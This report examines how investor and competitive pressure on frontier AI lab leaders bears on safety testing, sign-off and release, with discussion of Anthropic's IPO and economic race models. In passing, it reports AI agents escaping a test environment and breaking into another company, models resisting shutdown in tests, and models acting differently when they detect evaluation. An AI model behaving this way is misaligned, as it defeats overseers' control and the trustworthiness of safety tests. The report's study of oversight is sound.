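# Commercial and reputational pressure on AI lab leaders to show capability gains, and its effect on safety teams

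## How a frontier lab tests and approves a new model

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders need capital, customers, staff and a good reputation, and visible gains in what their models can do help them get all four. The same leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Critics, including former employees and the state of California, say the pursuit of visible gains has crowded out safety work. The labs reply that their testing is sound and that they have held models back to their own disadvantage. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how a model gets from training to the public and who can stop it along the way.

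Each lab works under a safety framework, a set of rules that it writes and publishes itself and that matches dangerous abilities with the safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, by the count in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea. Google DeepMind's version is the Frontier Safety Framework. The details vary a good deal from lab to lab, but the documents have elements in common, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists: conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and some form of oversight inside and outside the company. (METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.)

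### From training to internal use

Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. During training they save copies, called checkpoints, which staff can test long before the run ends. These early copies need careful handling because models in development may not have completed their safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

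Until recently, the formal checks came later in the process. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls during development for a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, but allows the safeguards against misuse to wait until release. It requires full safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes to work up to "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation. In November, Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reported that OpenAI now requires an approved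 safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the lab's own employees use the model for practical work. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to the public. OpenAI writes that its senior review bodies "may" look at these decisions, which does not commit them to doing so.

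Anthropic handles internal use of its models mainly through reporting. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically treated as posing such risks.

### Who does the safety work

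"Safety team" is a loose term for several groups with different jobs. Labs divide the work among them differently, and the table shows the usual division.

| Group | During training and internal use | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Test checkpoints for dangerous abilities | Run the full set of safety evaluations and report the results | Retest when better ways of drawing out abilities appear |
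| Safeguards staff | Start building protections if a threshold looks close | Train refusals, build filters, try to break both | Watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix weaknesses |
| Alignment researchers | Look for cheating, deception or disregard of instructions | Assess whether the model might act against its developers' intentions | Study misbehaviour that users or monitors find |
| Security staff | Isolate the model and guard its weights (the numbers that make it up) | Limit who and what can reach it | Investigate breaches |
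| Governance staff | Settle which models the framework covers | Weigh the reports and recommend a decision | Propose changes to the framework |

Labs reorganise often enough that a team's name is a poor guide to whether its work continues. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that several teams now shared the work of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and that all governance was under one committee. Sixteen months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

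### Evaluations, safeguards and sign-off

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making such a threat on its own once someone connects it to the right equipment.

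Testing starts with automated evaluations, and for each one staff decide in advance what score counts as a warning sign. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which can involve laboratory studies, attacks on the model by human experts, or an assessment by an external evaluator. OpenAI says it wants automated tests, with periodic deep dives to check them, partly because it now releases models faster. The labs and their critics disagree about whether those checks are frequent enough.

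The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. If the group concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, pairs each with a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions.

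The group cannot block a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 for regulators, still refers readers to them. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its main framework.

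Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development or release. This version has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, normally receive the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case rests largely on a comparison with rivals' models. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy by July.

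The chief executive takes part in the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the people who run the tests have no veto at either company. The closest thing to a veto is the approval of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This arrangement is reasonable in that someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and answer to the board for the result, but it also means that commercial pressure on the chief executive bears directly on sign-off. An evaluator who objects has to persuade the decision-makers or use a complaints channel. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation and request a summary of test results, within limits for sensitive material. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and gives its board quarterly updates on them.

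### Release and the system card

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which some labs call a model card, reporting how it tested the model and what it found. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it sees a need to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and it publishes broader Risk Reports every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases. If a new model is significantly more capable than those covered in the last Risk Report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the model changes that report's analysis.

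Outsiders rely mainly on the system card to learn how a model was tested, but labs don't always publish one when they release the model. In April 2025 Obsolete described several cases. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was "not a frontier model". It had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that described the product as a frontier model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available, was in public use but still had no safety report when the article was published.

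### What a leader can announce, and what "pending" means

A capability announcement (a benchmark score, a demonstration or a scientific result) can come at any point in this process. During training, a leader can publish a promising checkpoint's score. Once staff are using the model internally, the lab may have a striking result to show. During safety evaluations, it can offer a preview or name a launch date, and on release day it can publish the announcement alongside the system card. OpenAI's 2025 framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy require checks related to developing, using and deploying a model, but neither requires a safety review before someone makes a public claim about what the model can do.

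In May 2026, OpenAI celebrated a mathematical result from an unreleased model. Two months later, it disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn the same model from internal use over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

Critics often object that a lab announced or released a model while safety evaluations were "pending". The word can mean four things:

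- Not begun: nobody has run the test, so the lab itself doesn't know the answer.
- Unfinished: the test is under way, and anyone who acts on it is acting on partial results.
- Unreviewed: the testers have results, but the people with authority to recommend or decide have not yet weighed them.
- Unpublished: the lab has tested and reviewed the model, and outsiders have not seen the findings.

These failings have different remedies. A test that nobody has begun may need more staff or computing power, and an unfinished one may need more time. Unreviewed results point to a problem of authority inside the company. A lab with unpublished results may have made an excellent decision, but nobody else can check it. Unfinished tests are normal in the middle of training but serious on the day of release.

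OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows that a lab can be open about unfinished work. It first told the public that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran further evaluations and confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Deep Research is harder to classify. It looks like a case of unpublished results, but a late report doesn't show when the testing ended or who reviewed it. A missing system card could have any of the four meanings, and much of the public argument over particular launches arises because people assume different ones.

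### What outsiders can see, and how far to trust it

Most of the testing and approval process happens inside the company, out of public view. Some of the secrecy has a good reason, since a detailed account of how a model fails a bioweapons test could help someone make a weapon, and some of it protects trade secrets. Even employees may see little of the process. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

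Regulation has made the process only slightly more public. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months, but the reports go privately to a state office. According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed that requirement and lawmakers dropped it in negotiations.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four external evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), offering them access to checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the terms Apollo published, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking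 to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

The public therefore learns about any particular decision from sources of uneven quality. These are, roughly from strongest to weakest, sworn testimony, company documents, named accounts, court allegations and anonymous reports.

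Sworn testimony ranks highest because a witness who lies risks prosecution and usually faces questions from the other side. Witnesses still misremember, and many have a stake in the outcome. Company documents show precisely what a lab promised, but they are much weaker evidence that it kept the promise. They are most persuasive when they record something unfavorable to the company. Anthropic, for example, reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. There is little reason to doubt these lapses, though the judgment that they posed minimal risk is Anthropic's own.

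People who describe a lab's practices under their own names put their reputations at stake, and others can check their claims. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, objected that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for risky tasks. Readers could check this by comparing the old and new versions of the framework. Named speakers still have their own interests, and may now work for a rival.

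California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and counting the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro. These are one side's claims until a court tests them. The number of incidents can be checked, and the litigation may produce documents that settle it, but the claim about culture will be harder to prove.

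Anonymous reports rank last because readers can't judge the source's position or motives and have to rely on the outlet's care. They still matter because people who fear for their jobs may speak only anonymously. Several independent sources who agree on a detail can outweigh a company's general denial, and a document can prove an anonymous claim.

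## Why investors reward visible capability gains

A frontier lab commits to chips and data centres years before it knows what customers will pay for the models it trains on them. In the meantime, investors have to cover the gap between its spending and its revenue. They can see fairly easily what a model can do, but they see little of how well the lab has tested it. Leaders who need their money therefore have good reason to demonstrate capability.

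### Computing bills and outside capital

In spring 2026 a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI closed its case with recorded depositions from Tasha McCauley, a former board member, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI used the depositions to show that its leaders believed they needed massive outside investment to pay for computing. The testimony was sworn, but it also suited OpenAI's defence.

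Anthropic's accounts, made public in October 2026, give a better idea of the costs. They appeared in its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its operating loss was $693 million. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, mainly because it had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and an accounting rule counts that increase as a loss.

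The future bills are far larger. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports from the filing that Anthropic has promised to pay more than $70 billion for computing over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gave a lower total earlier, roughly $500 billion, including $110 billion to Amazon, $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX, and noted that the total depends on how one counts. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

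Anthropic's income is less certain. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the prospectus's risks that, if growth disappoints, fixed costs could leave the company short of cash or in default on its financing. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the computing bill alone for the next 12 months.

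At the end of June, Anthropic still held most of the money it had ever raised, so it isn't desperate. The pressure is long-term because the company's commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and that will happen only if customers prefer its models to a rival's.

The table lists the main figures. The nine-month revenue comes from International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. That article relies on a South Korean newspaper's reading of the filings and discloses that Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped produce the article.

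| Anthropic | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2023 | $41 million | Prospectus |
| Revenue, 2024 | $386 million | Prospectus |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.58 billion | Prospectus |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | About $33.2 billion | Filings, as the press reported them |
| Capital raised by 30 June 2026 | $141.1 billion | Prospectus |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion | Prospectus |
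| Valuation, April 2026 | About $380 billion | Press |
| Valuation, May 2026 | $965 billion | Private funding round |
| Valuation, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Price of the public offering |
| Further sale of non-voting shares to technology companies | About $26 billion, planned | Press, from unnamed reports |

OpenAI has no public filing of this kind. International Business Times, citing unnamed reports, says the company has applied confidentially to list its shares and aims to do so by 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit. Outsiders depend on company announcements and press reports, often from unnamed people, for OpenAI's revenue and valuation. Those figures deserve less trust than Anthropic's until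 OpenAI publishes its own prospectus.

### What investors can see

An investor can follow a lab's revenue, compare its benchmark scores with those of rivals, and try the product. Safety is much harder for an investor to check, and it isn't easy for the lab either. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good safety result may not mean the model is safe. Anthropic concedes in its draft prospectus that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

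Analysts do ask about safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. He also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models, which makes safety partly a cost. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies for investors, gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 before the filing and said the final score could be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. Its open questions concerned the company's legal form, the founders' voting control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An investor could answer all of these reasonable questions without learning whether anyone had tested a model properly.

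Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, which thezvi considers poor by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown largely to model quality, since users disliked several Claude releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4 percent on the news, he thinks because traders already knew about the models. This is one commentator's reading, and he mentions other possible causes, including seasonal demand and customers' objections to Anthropic's data-retention rules. But if he is right, leaders whose models fall behind can expect to see the effect on revenue within months.

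In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After Reuters pointed out the mistake, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, roughly 8 percent. The fall is unclear evidence that markets punish a weak demonstration, though many people have cited it as proof. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before the fall, so investors may have been reacting to a new competitor. Bard's false answer was also a failure of reliability as much as of capability.

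Research on share prices doesn't establish whether investors reward labs for visible capability gains. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that after the release of ChatGPT, American companies where generative AI could affect more of the employees' work earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than companies where it could affect less. That difference measures what investors expected businesses to gain from using AI, and is weak evidence of what a lab gains by announcing a model. Labs have been hard to study because OpenAI and Anthropic had no daily share price, and Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. Anthropic's listing gives researchers a daily share price for a company that sells little besides AI.

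### A job with two tasks, only one of them measurable

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. A common example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and so spends less time on everything the test leaves out. The same reasoning can apply to a chief executive who must produce both capability and safety for investors.

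In the model, an employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent") for two tasks. Call the hours on capability t₁ and the hours on safety t₂. The employer can't observe the hours, only an imperfect signal of each: x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are random errors. The worker's pay is

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here β is a fixed salary, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured capability and measured safety. If the safety signal is mostly noise, a large α₂ makes pay depend on luck, and the employer has to raise the salary to compensate a worker who dislikes risk. A noisier signal therefore justifies a smaller reward. If nobody can measure safety work, α₂ is effectively zero.

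Effort also places a burden on the worker, C, which depends on the hours spent on both tasks. The worker adds hours to each task until the added burden of another hour equals the pay for it. The tasks compete if working longer on one makes each hour on the other more tiring.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a chief executive cares about both tasks and would spend five hours a day on each without any reward. Let u be the capability hours above five and v the safety hours above five, and let C = ½u² + ½v² + ½uv measure how much the executive dislikes departing from those hours. The last term means that more time on one task makes extra time on the other more unpleasant. If the reward is α₁ per hour for capability work and zero for safety work, the executive chooses hours so that u + ½v = α₁ and v + ½u = 0, which gives u = 4α₁/3 and v = −2α₁/3. Suppose also that an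 hour of safety work is worth three times as much to the employer as an hour of capability work.

| Reward for capability (α₁) | Hours on capability | Hours on safety | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 16 |

As the reward rises, the executive works 14 hours instead of 10, but the employer still ends up worse off because the executive spends time on the more lucrative task that would otherwise have gone to safety. This happens even though nobody in the example has stopped caring about safety or decided to cut it.

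Holmström and Milgrom also work out the best reward for the measurable task when the other goes unrewarded:

α₁ = (p₁ − p₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the values of an hour on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the capability signal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task makes the other. In the example, the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½, or −½, so the best reward is negative and the employer should discourage capability work. If an hour of safety were worth only as much as an hour of capability, the numerator would be +½ and a modest reward would make sense. Whether to reward capability work in this model therefore depends on how much safety is worth and how strongly the two tasks compete.

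A chief executive differs from the worker in the model in several ways, and these differences don't all have the same effect. Investors don't pay Altman or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for each benchmark point, but a leader who owns shares gains when the company's value rises. A visible safety disaster could wipe out much of that value, so the reward for safety isn't zero. Investors also have less power than an employer. Anthropic's public shareholders can't dismiss its founders, and their main leverage is threatening not to buy the next batch of shares.

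Unlike the worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model, who can't buy more hours, a chief executive can use extra revenue to hire more safety staff. Capability and safety work then compete for computing power, senior staff and the weeks before a launch. In one respect the real situation is worse than the model. The model's employer wants both tasks done, but investors may not value safety as highly as the public does, since many victims of a catastrophe would own no shares.

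### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, in the largest offering on record. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which the company received about $79.4 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. By the fourth day of its presentations, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as it was offering, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Two days after the sale, an Anthropic mathematician announced a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Associated Press reports.

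Anthropic gave these buyers more than 90 pages of risks. It told them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reported that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests, and that some behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for the company to insure.

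Anthropic gave investors a mixed message about safety delays. It said it had restricted the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, even though this might reduce near-term revenue. Its legal status as a public benefit corporation lets it refuse deals on safety grounds even when shareholders would make more by accepting. But Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

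thezvi, who read the filing closely, found little appetite for slowing down alone. By his account, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company, but wants any slower pace to apply to the whole industry. It also expects to lose to rivals if it fails to get its models to improve their successors. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound as much like an ordinary business as it could. Most news coverage went the other way and treated the warnings as astonishing.

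Both reactions are partly right. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits, so the document is stronger evidence than a blog post. But lawyers write risk sections partly to protect the company, and listing dangers doesn't commit anyone to avoiding them. The warnings do show that buyers knew about the risk and paid more than the company first asked. The price alone doesn't show whether they trusted Anthropic to manage the risk or left it out of their calculations because a shareholder can't lose more than the investment.

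The founders can outvote their investors on most matters because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who might demand a faster launch, but it also prevents shareholders worried about safety from forcing a slower one.

### Staff who own shares

Founders and employees also have a financial interest in a lab's growth. Anthropic's seven founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the company's public offering, and each would keep a stake worth more than $18 billion at the top of the original price range, according to Business Today. WPXI's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* reports that the listing also lets employees begin to sell the shares they have earned, which will make many of them millionaires.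 OpenAI's employees had a share sale pending when the company's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

The best evidence about an individual comes from the Musk trial. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he had called Musk's plan to race for advanced AI unsafe and "reckless". Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues, including Amodei, later gave Achiam a joke trophy for being a jackass "for safety". OpenAI created its for-profit arm a year after the quarrel. Under cross-examination by Musk's lawyers, Achiam confirmed that his stake in OpenAI is now worth more than $10 million. Nothing in the testimony suggests that money changed his views, but he now gains financially when OpenAI's valuation rises.

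Equity can also make people more independent. Someone who has sold a few million dollars of stock can afford to resign, while someone waiting for shares to vest or for a chance to sell them has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, and thezvi notes that the company gives them special votes on certain matters, roughly in proportion to their pledges. A pledge removes the personal gain from those shares, but a higher share price still means more money for the cause. Anthropic has also warned investors that employees who joined for the safety mission might lose trust in management if they think the company is falling short.

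### Does safety sell?

If customers reward safety, much of the conflict in the two-task model disappears. Businesses give these models access to their code, records and customers. A model that invents facts or fails to follow instructions can seriously harm them, and most can switch to another provider. Work on getting models to follow instructions improves both the product and its safety. In the formula, C₁₂ becomes negative, meaning that effort on one task makes the other easier, so a reward for capability raises the hours spent on both.

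Labs also have reason to fear accidents, including those at other labs. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Product revenue also pays for safety researchers and the computing power they use. A lab that refused to compete would have neither, and would have less influence over how its rivals behave. Anthropic seems to support this argument. It courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety, and its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025.

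The growth is real, but its cause is uncertain because Anthropic also sells one of the leading coding tools. If thezvi's account of the disappointing third quarter is correct, customers hesitated when the models seemed less useful than OpenAI's, although Anthropic's reputation for caution had not obviously changed. This is consistent with safety helping to win customers only once the model is good enough.

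Customers also dislike some safeguards. When both companies released models in early September 2026, Anthropic advertised that its new ones would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer interventions over cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic's tone as the commercially friendly one. Fewer interruptions may mean more accurate filters, which would benefit everyone. But customers notice false alarms and don't see the attacks that filters stop, so commercial pressure pushes companies harder to reduce false alarms than to stop attacks.

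Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model is the most interesting case for the optimists. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that the decision could help the company in the long run. Investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion when she wrote in April and at $965 billion in May, so caution plainly didn't ruin it. But announcing that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its power, and Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly at the time. The higher valuation therefore doesn't show that investors would reward a delay that made a lab look slow.

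*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) helps explain why the evidence divides this way. Trout distinguishes accidents involving a company's product, which the market gives the seller a reason to prevent, from catastrophes that harm outsiders, which it gives the seller too little reason to prevent. A bank, for example, will pay extra for a model that doesn't corrupt its accounts, but has much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. Labs have even less incentive to prevent such catastrophes through safety research, because they pay for it up front and rivals share the benefits. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favours a form of compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

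Revenue funds some safety work, but outsiders can't tell how much. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July 2026. Six percent of a fast-growing budget may be a lot of computing power, and some safety work depends more on people than on machines. A single week's figure doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, called safety work "resource-intensive", described its returns as unclear, and gave no figure for safety spending.

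## How rivals' launches set the timetable

Customers and investors compare a lab's models with what its rivals currently offer. A lab that spends two more months on testing can therefore fall behind even if its work is going well. Researchers have studied this pressure with mathematical models and at least one experiment, and some labs now acknowledge it in their own documents.

### A race in which caution costs speed

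*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. This is a more extreme contest than a race to release the next chatbot.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

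Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting precautions gains a team little.

Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then it has only added risk. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

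se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

Here the safety level, s, is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Yet both would be better off if they agreed on total safety, since each would still win half the time with no risk of disaster. Adding teams lowers safety further, to 0.5 with three teams and 0.3 with five.

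Armstrong and his co-authors then varied what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second-place team. The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is the size of its lead. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

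The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, risk-taking team will win. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

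The table gives only limited support to the people who sometimes cite the model as proof that labs shouldn't reveal their progress. Most of the added risk appears when teams learn their own strength, which a lab can hardly avoid. Making every team's strength public then adds two points of risk in one case and removes three or four in others.

The size of the gap between labs matters more for capability announcements. A leading lab has reason to cut its precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind, and can take more if it learns that its lead is long. A rival's exaggerated claim could therefore do harm if the leader believed it. If a lab published a benchmark score before a rival's launch, the rival might shorten its testing even if the scored model were months from release.

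The model ends when one team wins, whereas real labs release new AI systems every few months and can recover from a late release. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes a product better. Each team chooses alone, so the model doesn't show what happens if rivals try to make a deal.

Later work suggests that secrecy can be harmful in that situation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A lab can use information about a rival to calculate how much to skimp on safety, but it can also use it to check that the rival is keeping its word.

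### An experiment with paying stakes

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. They analysed data from 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round, with 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

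A player who won or tied after playing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds played Unsafe multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Even at the 90 percent maximum, players are strongly tempted to play Unsafe. If both play safe in every round of a nine-round game, they tie and get 59 units each. If one plays Unsafe just once, that player can win the whole prize by half a step, with a setback risk of only 10 percent. That player's expected payoff rises to about 99 units.

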